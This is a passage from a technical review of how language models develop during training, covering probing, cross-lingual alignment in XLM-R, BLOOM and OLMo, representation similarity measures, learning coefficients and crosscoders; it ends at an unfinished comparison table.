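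If a probe trained before fine-tuning fails afterward but a newly trained one succeeds, the information has moved or changed form. A monitor that relies on a probe therefore needs retraining after each round of fine-tuning, even when the model has forgotten nothing.

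## Do languages become aligned during multilingual pretraining, and does the alignment last?

Multilingual models usually learn from text that doesn't mark which sentences are translations of one another. Even so, they often represent a property, such as whether a noun is plural, in much the same way across languages. The degree to which they do so is their cross-lingual alignment. Alignment is useful because a classifier trained on plentiful English labels may also work in Swahili, where labels are scarce. Checkpoint studies mostly agree that alignment grows during pretraining. Some also report later declines, but the sharpest of these probably comes from a damaged file.

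### Probes, neurons and tasks

Researchers can train a probe on one language and test it on another. If a part-of-speech probe trained on English also tags Finnish correctly, the model must encode part of speech along similar directions in both languages. A failure is harder to interpret, because the directions may match even though the probe's threshold is wrong for the second language, which can happen after fine-tuning.

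A second method compares neurons, here meaning positions in the activation vector. For each language, the researcher finds the k neurons that carry the most information about a property. If these sets are A and B, the overlap is

$$\frac{|A\cap B|}{k}.$$

Two random sets of k neurons out of d overlap by k/d on average, so sets of 50 neurons out of 1,024 would overlap by about 4.9%. Overlap can miss alignment if the information is redundant, because the search may pick different neurons for two languages that share a direction. It can also overstate alignment, because two languages may use the same neurons with opposite signs.

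The third method, zero-shot cross-lingual transfer, is to fine-tune the model on a task in English and test it in other languages without giving it examples in those languages. This method is closest to practical use, but Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, warn that fine-tuning changes the model under study. Models can also use shortcuts in the test data, such as words that a question shares with its answer.

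### XLM-R across 1.5 million steps

Blevins, Gonen and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Analyzing the Mono- and Cross-Lingual Pretraining Dynamics of Multilingual Language Models*, used the first method. They retrained XLM-R, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa with 12 layers and 270 million parameters, on text in 100 languages, ranging from over 300 gigabytes for English to about 0.1 for languages such as Xhosa. They saved 39 checkpoints and trained linear probes on the final layer for four tasks: part of speech, whether a grammatical link connects two words, the type of that link, and inference, here with three possible answers.

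Scores for probes trained and tested on the same language rose early and in about the same order as in English models. The probe for links reached 98% of its best score by step 20,000 in every language. Inference took more than 100,000 steps in most languages and never became very decodable, with best scores between 54 and 63% where guessing gives 33%.

Transfer between languages came later. On average, a language pair reached 98% of its best transfer score at step 115,000 for links, 200,000 for part of speech, 209,000 for link types and 274,000 for inference. Individual pairs varied widely, and transfer developed in the expected order across the four tasks in only about 21% of them. A random order would match in 4% of pairs, or 8% if the first two tasks could swap places, so the expected order occurs more often than chance but poorly predicts any single pair.

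Transfer developed sooner between similar languages. On the three grammatical tasks, the rank correlation between syntactic distance and the step at which transfer reached 95% of its best level was about 0.5. For inference, it was only 0.08. The amount of pretraining text in either language was a much weaker predictor of when transfer developed.

Transfer also depended on direction. On inference, for 12 of the 14 non-English languages, probes did at least as well on English as on the language they were trained on. Swahili and Arabic were the hardest languages to transfer into on this task. Japanese transferred poorly in both directions, although probes trained and tested on Japanese did well.

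Later in training, the final layer's scores fell in many languages and language pairs, so the finished model often did worse than an earlier checkpoint, even though the model kept getting better at predicting blanked-out text in every language.

To see whether the information had moved to other layers, Blevins and colleagues probed those layers. In the within-language tests, the best layer beat the final one on average by 7.6 points on link types and 2.9 on inference. The gaps for transfer were similar. On a test that uses no probe and matches words in a sentence with those in its translation by comparing their vectors, the gap was 14 F1 points.

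They also averaged the layer numbers at each checkpoint, weighting each layer by its score. Over training, this average moved down by as much as 2.8 layers within a language and by 1.0 to 1.7 layers, on average, across languages. But the lowest layers never transferred well across languages, even where they did fairly well within a language.

### Shared grammar neurons in BLOOM

Wang, Minervini and Ponti (2024), in *Probing the Emergence of Cross-lingual Alignment during LLM Training*, measured neuron overlap in BLOOM, a family of GPT-type models trained on 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages. They studied models with 560 million, 1.1 billion and 1.7 billion parameters, whose activation vectors have 1,024, 1,536 and 2,048 dimensions, respectively.

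They looked for the 50 neurons that best predicted a property in each language. With 1,024 neurons there are about 10<sup>85</sup> possible sets, far too many to test, so they trained a linear probe while masking out random neurons, which let the same weights work with any subset. They then built the set one neuron at a time, adding whichever most improved the probe's predictions on held-out words. To keep the probe from memorising words, they put forms of the same word, such as "eat" and "ate", in the same part of the data.

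In the finished 560M model, overlap was highest for number and gender, at layers 13 and 17. Wang and colleagues used these two layers for all checkpoints and added part of speech because it covers the most languages. Overlap for case and mood averaged 7% and 8%, not far above the 4.9% expected by chance.

The smallest model had the highest overlap for most of training. Part of its lead is due to chance, because random sets of 50 neurons overlap less in the larger models (3.3% in the 1.1B model and 2.4% in the 1.7B model).

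They then fine-tuned each checkpoint on English inference and part-of-speech data and tested it in other languages. The table gives the correlation between neuron overlap and transfer, computed in two ways. The first averages over languages, with one point per checkpoint. The second has one point for each language paired with English at each checkpoint.

| Model | Usable checkpoints | Inference, averages | Inference, pairs | Part of speech, averages | Part of speech, pairs |
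|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 560M | 6 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| 1.1B | 8 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| 1.7B | 4 | 0.40 (not significant) | 0.57 | 0.26 (not significant) | 0.53 |

The high correlations for the averages may come from a single checkpoint. In the 560M model, overlap almost vanished at step 600,000 and transfer fell to about chance. If the other five checkpoints showed no relation between overlap and transfer, and this one lay five standard deviations below their mean on both, the correlation over all six would still be 25/31, or about 0.81.

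The correlation across language pairs is better evidence that overlap and transfer go together, since it holds in the 1.7B model, which never collapsed. But closely related languages would probably score high on both measures at any checkpoint, so this correlation doesn't establish that transfer improves because overlap grows during training.

### A collapse that may be a bad file

The 1.1B model had a similar collapse at step 400,000 and then recovered. Performance in English also fell in both models. Only the 1.7B model's overlap grew steadily, so Wang and colleagues suggest that small models are more likely to pass through bad regions of the space of possible weights. They also say that a mistake in saving the checkpoints could explain the drops.

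For the 560M model, a mistake is much more likely. *There might be some thing wrong with the 500,000 and 600,000 step*, a thread by TingchenFu on the checkpoints' download page, lists each checkpoint's perplexity on English text. Perplexity fell from 392 at step 1,000 to about 50, but at step 600,000 it was 320,322, which is worse than giving each of BLOOM's roughly 250,000 tokens the same probability. The finished 560M model has normal neuron overlap, so either the model recovered completely before the end of training or the step-600,000 file is damaged. Riemenschneider and Frank excluded two checkpoints of this model as apparently corrupted, citing the same thread.

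Other BLOOM files are certainly wrong. In *Please, check the intermediate models you uploaded seriously!!!*, ErikaaWang, whose username matches the one on the neuron study's code repository, reported that three pairs of supposedly different checkpoints gave identical outputs. Two of the pairs belong to the 1.7B model, one at steps 1,000 and 10,000 and the other at steps 250,000 and 300,000. Wang and colleagues discarded all four files, so their curve for this model leaves out the end of the run, where the 560M model's collapse appeared.

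Neither post covers the 1.1B model, so its drop is still unexplained. Measuring its perplexity at step 400,000 and checking whether its weights lie between those of the neighbouring checkpoints would probably settle the question.

### Concepts that become shared

Riemenschneider and Frank studied meaning rather than grammar, using the 560M and 7.1B BLOOM models and their own 257M-parameter model, which had more frequent checkpoints. Their data covered 200 concepts, such as "earthquake" and "joy", in Wikipedia sentences that they machine-translated from English into other languages. For each language, they scored every neuron inside the layers by how well its activity alone predicted whether a sentence contained the concept.

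In the 560M model, the scores in different languages became more strongly correlated during training. By the end, any two languages shared about one sixth of their 500 best neurons for a concept, and the shared neurons were concentrated in layers 10 to 17 of 24. This is far above chance, since two random sets of 500 from the model's roughly 100,000 neurons would overlap by about 0.5%. Riemenschneider and Frank instead compare the overlap with the model's more than 200 million neuron weights, but each neuron has 2,048 of these (1,024 incoming and 1,024 outgoing).

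They also trained a linear probe to identify the language of a sentence from one of its tokens. At step 1,000, it did well at every layer. By step 400,000, its accuracy had dropped to 57% at the first layer and had also declined in the middle layers, but it still did well at the last layers. The decline in the middle layers may accompany better alignment, because a layer that represents "house" and "casa" alike can retain less information about which language a word is in. Alignment doesn't explain the large drop at the first layer, though, where languages shared few concept neurons.

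To test whether the shared neurons affected the model's output, the researchers took the 500 neurons that best identified "earthquake" in Spanish text, set them to their typical values for that concept, and had the model write without a prompt. At training step 10,000, it wrote mainly in Spanish. At step 400,000, the text was still about earthquakes but mostly in English. The simplest explanation is that the neurons no longer encoded a specific language, so the model defaulted to the most common language in its training text. Using neurons selected from Swahili text never made the model write in Swahili.

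These results suggest that a model first represents each concept separately in each language and later merges these representations. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) learned a joint set of features across checkpoints and also found that multilingual models consolidate their features into cross-lingual ones.

In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) found little sign of a separate early stage. They studied 26 checkpoints of EuroLLM-1.7B, a model trained mainly on European languages, by changing its activations while it translated single words. For example, they averaged the activations for "mill" from several translation prompts, such as Spanish to English and Polish to Russian, and inserted the average while the model was translating "skirt" from Estonian to French. If the model then writes "moulin", French for "mill", the average must encode the concept in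 a form that French output can use.

From early in training, using activations averaged across languages worked about as well as asking the model to translate "mill" directly, or better, for most language pairs. Activations from English alone were not clearly better than this average when the output was Russian or Chinese. Körner and colleagues conclude that shared representations emerge early and stay fairly stable.

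The two accounts are compatible if the language-specific stage is short. BLOOM had been trained on fewer than 6 billion tokens by step 10,000, when its concept neurons still produced Spanish. EuroLLM's 26 checkpoints cover 4 trillion tokens, or one per 150 billion if they are evenly spaced. Körner and colleagues repeated part of their experiment on Apertus 8B, but its first checkpoint also comes too late to show such a stage.

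How much languages share also depends on the type of word. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) compared models trained on different mixtures of languages. Even when 90% of the training text was English, five languages shared features for content words in the middle layers, while prepositions relied on language-specific features. Körner and colleagues tested only nouns, so their results may overstate how much of a language becomes shared.

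### Facts in twelve languages

Alignment doesn't guarantee that a model can use what it learned in one language when answering in another. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one that studied RoBERTa, ran a behavioural test in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*. They asked an English-centred 7B OLMo for the same 1,197 facts in 12 languages, using checkpoints up to step 400,000, or about 1.7 trillion tokens.

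In English, the model answered about 80% of the questions correctly by step 50,000 and improved little afterwards. Arabic, Japanese and Korean levelled off very early, well below English, while Catalan, French and Spanish kept improving. A language's script seemed to matter more than its ancestry. Turkish, which is unrelated to English but uses the Latin alphabet, kept improving, whereas Greek, a distant relative of English with its own alphabet, levelled off early.

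A language's consistency with English was the number of facts that the model knew in both languages divided by the number it knew in at least one. Consistency closely followed accuracy in the other language, largely because of this formula. If the model knows 80% of the facts in English and 20% in Arabic, all of which it also knows in English, consistency is 20/80, or 25%. If it knew 40% in Arabic, consistency would be 50%.

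How often a fact appeared in the training text strongly affected recall. Liu and colleagues counted the documents that mention both the subject and the answer. The correlation between the logarithm of this count and the probability of a correct answer was 0.95 at step 30,000 and 0.93 at step 400,000. Predicting whether the model knows an individual fact is much harder. A classifier that used only a frequency threshold was 82% accurate for English, but always predicting that the model knows the fact would be about 80% accurate.

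In the other languages, the model also knew many rare facts that fell below the threshold. Liu and colleagues attribute most of these to transfer from English, which mostly happened early in training. Many of the facts concerned relations with few possible answers, such as continent or religion, so some may be lucky guesses. Their stronger evidence comes from comparing each question's activations with those of its English translation. After about 50,000 steps, the two were more similar for rare facts that the model got right than for those it got wrong. But similarity also kept growing for the facts it got wrong, so better alignment was not enough for the model to recall them.

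### Which explanations fit the declines

The XLM-R decline and the BLOOM collapse have little in common. XLM-R lost accuracy on some probes while its text prediction kept improving. The 560M BLOOM failed at everything at once, including English, and a damaged file is enough to explain it. A shift between layers could lower neuron overlap at the two layers Wang and colleagues probed, but it couldn't make a model's English predictions worse than random.

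For XLM-R, a shift between layers is the best-supported explanation, since lower layers kept improving and overtook the final one. But Blevins and colleagues tested individual layers only on link types, inference and word matching, with a few languages for each. They did not test part of speech this way, though transfer also declined notably there, so that information may have become harder to decode at every layer.

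The final layer may lose this information because it specialises in predicting tokens, which must be in a particular language. BLOOM fits this account, because its last layer identifies languages well and has little neuron overlap. XLM-R fits less well, since earlier studies cited by Wang and colleagues found substantial overlap at its output layer and those of other fully trained encoders. Nobody has tested whether text prediction improved most in the languages whose probe scores fell most.

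Blevins and colleagues' data offer little support for their suggestion that languages compete for limited capacity. The languages that lost most on one task were not the ones that lost most on another, and on inference the languages with more pretraining text tended to lose more (a rank correlation of 0.56 over 15 languages). Competition that mainly hurt the languages with the least text should produce the opposite pattern. Riemenschneider and Frank use limited capacity to explain why languages come to share neurons, but they found the same trends in the 7.1B model as in one a twelfth of its size. A proper test would train models of several sizes on the same text and then vary the number of languages at a fixed size.

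XLM-R trained on the same corpus throughout, so a change in the training data can't explain its decline. Data may still affect alignment. In the last 10% of EuroLLM's training, the developers introduced texts translated between many languages instead of mainly to and from English, and word translation improved, especially for languages with less training text. But they also cut the share of English and raised the share of high-quality text from 9% to 34%, so the translated texts may not be the cause. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) compares OLMo 2, trained mainly on English, with the multilingual Apertus at matching token counts. This controls for the amount of text, but the models differ in more than their mix of languages.

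None of these studies varied the learning rate, so its effect on alignment is unknown. The XLM-R decline could also be partly a probe artefact, since the probes used the same learning rate and maximum number of passes at every checkpoint. The XLM-R checkpoints are public, so anyone could check this by rescaling the activations and retraining the probes.

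## What do other ways of tracking a network's development show that probes do not?

A probe can only test for a property that somebody has thought of and labelled. Researchers can also follow a network through training by comparing its activations with those of another checkpoint, measuring the shape of the loss around its weights, searching its activations, without labels, for features, or changing the training and seeing what the network fails to learn.

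### Similarity between two sets of activations

The simplest alternative is to run the same text through two checkpoints and calculate how alike their activations are, as Merchant and colleagues did for BERT before and after fine-tuning. Two measures dominate this work. Raghu and colleagues introduced one of them in *SVCCA* (2017), whose name stands for singular vector canonical correlation analysis. Each checkpoint gives a table with one row per token and one column per number in the activation vector. The method then has three steps:

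1. Rotate each table so that its columns run from the most variable direction to the least, and keep only the leading columns that together hold 99% of the variance.
2. Find one direction in each reduced table such that the tokens' values along the two directions correlate as strongly as possible. Then find the next pair, uncorrelated with the first, and so on.
3. Average the correlations ρ<sub>i</sub> over the pairs, where m<sub>1</sub> and m<sub>2</sub> are the sizes of the two layers:

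$$\bar\rho = \frac{1}{\min(m_1,m_2)}\sum_i \rho_i$$

The other measure is linear CKA (centred kernel alignment). If X and Y are the two tables, with the mean of each column subtracted, then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^{\mathsf T}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\mathsf T}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\mathsf T}Y\|_F}.$$

The double bars with the subscript F mean the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The numerator adds up the squared covariances between every column of X and every column of Y, and the denominator scales the result so that identical tables score 1. The formula is the dependence measure that Qian and colleagues used on Amber, with dot products in place of their similarity function and this scaling added.

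Rotating one network's activations changes neither measure. This helps when comparing training runs, because probes from two BERT runs point in nearly unrelated directions even though both runs learned the same things. But both measures can miss a change that greatly affects a probe. Suppose each activation has two numbers. The first has a large variance and is unrelated to the property. The second is +1 for every positive example and −1 for every negative one, so its variance is 1. At a later checkpoint, the first number is unchanged, but the second has become unrelated noise with the same variance.

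| Variance of the strong number | SVCCA | Linear CKA | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.99 | from 100% to 50% |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | from 100% to 50% |

CKA weights each direction by its variance, so losing the weak one barely changes its score. SVCCA gives equal weight to every direction it keeps, so it detects the loss in the first case. In the second case, the strong number holds 99.01% of the variance, so SVCCA discards the weak one before the comparison. This is a realistic worry, because Lampinen and colleagues found that strong features dominated the activations of their small networks.

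Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity Through Statistical Testing*, proposed that a good measure of representation similarity should react to changes that affect what a network can do, including how well a probe works on it, and ignore changes that don't. To test this, they varied the random initialisation and deleted some of the activations' main directions of variation. Each popular measure had a different weakness, a simpler classical method did surprisingly well, and in some settings every measure failed.

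Both measures also need the same text on both sides, which is partly why Müller-Eberstein and colleagues used subspace angles instead.

Researchers can also compare a network with the brain as it trains. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* reports that the 7B OLMo 2 began to predict activity in the left hemisphere better than in the right at about the time it learned to prefer grammatical sentences. Its arithmetic and general knowledge developed on different schedules.

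### A language model compared with taggers

A similarity score alone doesn't show which property a network represents. Saphra and Lopez (2018) addressed this in *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, which they call the first study of the learning dynamics of neural language models. They compared the language model with other networks, each trained on a single linguistic task. They reasoned that if the language model represents part of speech, its activations should resemble those of a network trained only on part of speech.

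Saphra and Lopez trained a two-layer LSTM language model, which reads a text one word at a time, for 50 passes over 227 million words of Wikipedia. The taggers were one-layer LSTMs that predicted the next word's part of speech, its class by meaning, or its topic, defined as the Wikipedia article it came from. After each pass, Saphra and Lopez calculated the SVCCA score between the language model and each finished tagger.

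Two language models that differed only in their initial weights reached a similarity of at most about 0.64, which is a practical ceiling for the similarity scores. Saphra and Lopez trained taggers on shuffled tags to find a floor. Even these taggers resembled the language model to some degree, because every network trained on English text learns some of the same regularities.

The language model's recurrent layers were most similar to those of the part-of-speech tagger, less similar to the semantic tagger's, and least similar to the topic tagger's. Similarity to the topic tagger also took longest to stabilise. Early in training, this similarity was lower than that for the tagger with shuffled topics, but it rose later. Saphra and Lopez suggest that the model first discards the wider context that would reveal the topic and later learns to keep more of it. As the model's word vector layer specialised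 in predicting words, it grew less similar to the taggers' word vectors.

Topic information may emerge late only in this kind of network, because in BERT it became decodable as early as part of speech did. The topic tagger was also weak, naming the right article only 36% of the time (5% with shuffled labels), whereas the part-of-speech tagger was right 50% of the time (21% with shuffled labels). A language model could therefore represent topics well without resembling the topic tagger.

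Saphra and Lopez also ran ordinary probes, which gave nearly flat curves, and concluded that probes are ineffective for studying how networks learn. I think the curves were flat mostly because of when they took their checkpoints. They took the first measurement after a full pass over the text, which is about 162,000 steps at 40 sequences of 35 words per step. In BERT and Pythia, the steep phase of the probe curves was over by about step 10,000. Saphra and Lopez's probe also had a hidden layer, which tends to flatten the curve further. Speed is a better-supported advantage of SVCCA. It uses one tagger for every checkpoint, so the SVCCA experiments took hours, while the probes took days.

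### The shape of the loss around the weights

The local learning coefficient measures how degenerate the loss is around a checkpoint's weights, without using activations. The loss is more degenerate when there are more ways to change the weights with little effect on it. The coefficient is low in broad, flat regions of the loss and high where the loss depends on many precise weight settings, so a network with a higher coefficient is more complex in this sense.

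The theory comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed. To estimate the coefficient for weights w\* and n training examples, a researcher proceeds as follows:

1. Calculate the loss L(w\*) at the checkpoint itself.
2. Start from w\* and take many small steps, each of which follows the gradient downhill, adds random noise and pulls the weights back towards w\*. The noise makes the weights wander around the neighbourhood and spend most of their time where the loss is low.
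3. Average the loss over the weights visited on the way.
4. Multiply the gap between that average and L(w\*) by nβ, where β is 1/log n:

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[L(w)] - L(w^*)\big), \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{\log n}$$

With a million examples, nβ is about 72,000. If the loss at nearby weights averages 0.001 above the checkpoint's loss, the coefficient is about 72.

In simple cases, the coefficient is a sum of contributions from each direction around w\*. A direction adds 1/2 if the loss rises with the square of the distance from w\*, however steep the rise is. It adds 1/4 if the loss rises with the fourth power, which makes the loss flatter near the bottom. A direction in which the loss doesn't change adds nothing. A network with 144 quadratic directions would therefore have a coefficient of 72 if the loss is flat in all the others, even if it has millions of weights.

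The learning coefficient also gives a reason to expect networks to develop in stages. In Watanabe's theory, a Bayesian learner with n examples favors the solution with the smallest value of nL + λ log n, where L is the loss and λ is the coefficient. Suppose one solution has a loss of 0.30 and a coefficient of 10, and a more complex one has a loss of 0.29 and a coefficient of 50. The learner favors the simple solution until n reaches about 43,000, then switches abruptly to the complex one. This is an analogy for real training, because networks trained by gradient descent are not Bayesian learners and more training steps are not quite the same as more examples.

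*The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (Hoogland et al., 2024) used the coefficient to divide the training of two small transformers into stages. One was a two-layer language model, and the other solved regression problems from examples in its input. Separate tests showed what the language model learned in each stage. It first predicted words from the single preceding word, then learned longer common phrases, and later developed the attention patterns that let it continue a sequence it had already seen in the same text.

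The coefficient requires no labels, and neither do the 14 weight statistics that van der Wal and colleagues used to sort Pythia checkpoints into states. But the coefficient reduces the whole network to one number, so a gain in complexity in one part can hide a loss in another. The result also depends on the step size, the noise level and the strength of the pull, which have to stay the same across checkpoints. Each checkpoint needs a new round of sampling, and each sampling step takes about as much compute as a training step, so long checkpoint series of large models require a lot of it.

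According to Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, a refined version of the coefficient can reveal the stages in which individual parts of a network, such as its attention layers, develop. Their own method, Concept Energy, connects the geometry of the loss to named properties, which the coefficient can't do.

### Where the loss is pushing

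Concept Energy starts from a probe. The probe's weights mark out a small set of directions in the activations, and the question is whether the next-token loss is particularly sensitive to changes along them. To find out, Wang and colleagues calculated the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations at up to eight positions in each of 1,000 texts. The gradient points in the direction in which a small change to the activation would raise the loss fastest. They then measured the share π of the gradients' total squared length that falls within the probe's directions, and compared it with the share that random directions would get. With k probe directions in a space of d dimensions, that share is k/d on average:

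$$\mathrm{OE} = \log_2\frac{\pi}{k/d}$$

In Pythia-1B, whose activations have 2,048 numbers, 16 random directions would capture 0.8% of the squared gradients. If a probe's 16 directions capture 3.1%, the score is 2. Concept Energy is this score minus the score of a control probe trained on randomly assigned labels for the same words. Subtracting the control's score removes the part that any probe gets from recognising particular words.

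They applied this to 19 checkpoints of the 410M and 1B Pythia models, with twelve properties ranging from word frequency to named entities. For the classification tasks, such as part of speech, the energy mostly peaked between steps 64 and 1,000 and then declined, though it usually stayed positive. Probe scores stayed level during this decline. For some properties based on word frequency, the energy rose again late in training. A probe curve can therefore be flat whether the loss has stopped shaping a property or is still reinforcing it.

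The first peak in energy came before the steepest rise in the probe's score for 11 of the 12 properties in the 410M model and 9 of 12 in the 1B model. It also came before the rise in the model's preference for correct verb agreement on BLiMP. The comparison somewhat favours this result, because it compares the earliest clear peak of the energy curve, which may have several, with the steepest interval of the other curve. Since the method takes its directions from a probe, it needs the same labels and inherits the probe's mistakes. It also can't establish that pressure from the loss made the property decodable.

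### Features found without labels

A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of vectors, called features, from unlabelled text, and rewrites each activation vector as the sum of a few of them. Ideally each feature is active on one recognisable kind of token, such as plural nouns for people. In *The Birth of Knowledge*, Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) applied such autoencoders across checkpoints, layers and model sizes, and report that features in several domains appear at clear thresholds of training time and model size.

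Separately trained dictionaries number their features differently, so it is hard to follow one feature from checkpoint to checkpoint. A crosscoder solves this by learning a single dictionary for several checkpoints at once. For a token x with activations a<sup>θ</sup>(x) at checkpoint θ, it calculates

$$f(x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_\theta W^\theta_{\mathrm{enc}}\,a^\theta(x) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat a^\theta(x) = W^\theta_{\mathrm{dec}}\,f(x) + b^\theta_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

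The function σ sets weak values to zero. The list f(x) records how active each feature is on the token, and all the checkpoints share it. Each checkpoint has its own table of vectors, W<sub>dec</sub>, which turns the list back into an approximation of that checkpoint's activations. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises active features in proportion to the length of their vectors. If a feature is not useful at a checkpoint, the penalty shrinks its vector there almost to zero. The length of a feature's vector across checkpoints therefore records when the feature existed.

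Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on the middle layers of the 160M and 6.9B Pythia models, using 32 checkpoints of each model and up to 98,304 features. Most features fell into two groups. Those in the first group existed in the randomly initialized network, dipped and recovered around step 128, and then faded. Those in the second began to form around step 1,000 and peaked at various later points, a few of them only late in training.

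Most features that emerged lasted for more than 60% of the 32 checkpoints. A feature that appears at step 1,000 and survives to the end covers only 21 checkpoints, or 66%, because the other 11 come before that step.

The features' directions were less stable. Around step 1,000, most features turned so far that their directions before and after were nearly perpendicular. They then rotated slowly, and at the end their directions were still somewhat similar to those just after the turn. A probe trained at step 500 would therefore fail at step 2,000 even for a feature present at both checkpoints.

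Ge and colleagues also found that features that respond to the previous token arose mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000, while those that help to continue a repeated sequence or depend on the wider context arose mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. The language model Claude Sonnet 4 rated the complexity of 100 sampled features from 1 to 5, and more complex features tended to peak later. The correlation was 0.31, so complexity accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in when features peak.

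*Crosscoding Through Time* used fewer checkpoints and examined which features matter for one task, subject-verb agreement. In Pythia-1B, accuracy on this task rose from about 50% to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens, or roughly steps 64 to 2,000. The study trained a crosscoder on the checkpoints at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens, then estimated how much setting a feature to zero would reduce each checkpoint's preference for the right verb form. The table gives each checkpoint's share of a feature's total effect.

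| Feature responds to | 1B tokens | 4B tokens | 286B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| the word piece "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Early in training, the model relied on detectors for particular word pieces and irregular forms, and later it relied more on detectors for whole grammatical classes. Much of this shift came after 4 billion tokens, when accuracy on the task had already levelled off. The 1B OLMo showed the same trend over a longer period. A probe for subject number would probably have shown a flat line over this stretch and missed the change in the cues the model used.

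The study counted how many of their ten most important agreement features pairs of languages shared in the multilingual model BLOOM-1B. For English, French, Spanish and Portuguese, the overlap dipped slightly between 6 and 55 billion tokens of training and was clearly higher by 341 billion, although accuracy was about the same at the last two points. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer features with the other languages, and most of the features Hindi did share detected punctuation and brackets.

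Finding the features takes no labels, but someone has to name each one by reading the texts on which it is most active and deciding what they have in common. By the study's own account, this is partly subjective. Features from very early checkpoints are especially hard to interpret. The estimates of each feature's effect come from gradients, which approximate the effect of removing the feature and don't guarantee a causal relationship. The dictionary also misses some information. When the reconstructed activations replaced the real ones, the model's loss usually rose by less than 0.2, but it rose by about 0.35 when the checkpoints were far apart in training.

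The choice of checkpoints can create or remove entire groups of features. He and colleagues fitted a crosscoder to the readout weights of Pythia-1B, which requires no text. When they used 32 checkpoints from the start of training, 24% of the features peaked early and then decayed, compared with 0.02% when they used only the checkpoints from step 256 onwards. The features that seem to vanish during training may be mostly left over from the random starting weights, and they won't appear in a study that leaves out the first few checkpoints.

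They also tested features by removing them. They took the activations of Pythia-1B at step 1,000 and scored the two verb forms with the dictionary's reconstruction of the final readout, which chose the right form 90% of the time. Without the eight most important features, accuracy fell to 49%, about chance. With only those eight it was 94%, and with eight comparable random features removed it was 93%. A probe would have found the single best direction for subject number, but not which parts of the model's own readout the choice of verb form depends on.

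### Suppressing a structure during training

All the methods so far observe a network that trained normally. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) intervened in the training itself to study how BERT's attention comes to follow grammar. In a fully trained BERT, some attention heads each specialise in one grammatical relation. For example, one head links a verb to its object and another links a noun to its adjective. Chen and colleagues call this syntactic attention structure.

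They measured it by reading a grammatical tree directly off the attention weights. For each type of relation they used the head that matches it best, and then counted the share of words that the heads attach to the correct other word. They pretrained BERT-Base with three seeds. In every run this share jumped within a short window, and the training loss fell steeply between steps 20,000 and 30,000. Accuracy on BLiMP's grammar tests took off only after the jump. To date such events, they looked for the step t at which the slope of a curve f increases most, comparing the stretches of length Δ before and after it:

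$$\arg\max_t\,\big[f(t+\Delta)-f(t)\big]-\big[f(t)-f(t-\Delta)\big]$$

The jump in attention structure came at the start of the loss drop, and the jump in grammar came in its second part. Between the two jumps, the activations rose in intrinsic dimension, an estimate of how many independent directions the data occupy. This estimate fell during most of the rest of training. The pattern differs from the two phases of Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby because the network was already simplifying its activations before the short phase in which they became more complex.

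Most of the steep rise in probe performance on BERT came before step 10,000. If the runs are comparable, a linear probe could read much of the grammar from the activations well before the attention heads specialised in it. The comparison is rough, because Chen and colleagues planned their runs for 1 million steps, half the length of the probed runs.

The order of events alone doesn't show that grammar depends on attention structure. In fact, runs with more of this structure were not better language models than runs with less. To test for a causal role, Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss:

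$$L(x) = L_{\mathrm{MLM}}(x) + \lambda\sum_i\sum_{x_j\in D(x_i)}\gamma(x_i,x_j)$$

L<sub>MLM</sub> is BERT's usual loss for predicting blanked-out words. D(x<sub>i</sub>) is the set of words that depend grammatically on word i, and γ is the largest attention weight between word i and a given dependent. A positive λ raises the loss when the network attends to grammatical neighbours, and a negative λ lowers it. The grammatical links came from an automatic parser. The table gives the results after 100,000 steps, averaged over three seeds. GLUE is a set of fine-tuning benchmarks.

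| Training | Loss | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| normal | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| structure encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| structure suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| structure suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Suppressing attention to grammatical neighbours removed the sudden gain in grammar, which is good evidence that this attention contributes to the gain. Encouraging this attention made the model worse at everything except BLiMP, where it made no difference.

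I don't think the evidence fully supports the paper's claim that the structure is necessary for grammatical ability. The suppressed model still got 67% of the BLiMP pairs right, where guessing gives 50%, and Chen and colleagues note that the model eventually finds other ways to represent some of this. The penalty also discourages every head from attending strongly to the words most closely tied to the one being predicted, so it removes useful information along with the specialisation. The rise in loss from 1.77 to 2.02 shows that the damage went beyond grammar.

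Suppressing the structure also had an effect that observation alone would not have revealed. The loss dipped earlier, at around step 6,000, which suggests that the network found a different way to improve its predictions. This strategy seems to compete with the attention structure. Lifting the penalty after 3,000 steps gave a model slightly better than the normal one, though the advantage was no longer significant after longer training. Lifting it much later meant that the attention structure did not form with its usual jump. The worst time to lift it was during the dip, which left the model worse on every measure.

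### The methods side by side

| Method | Labels needed | What it compares | Blind spots | Cost | Can it show a cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
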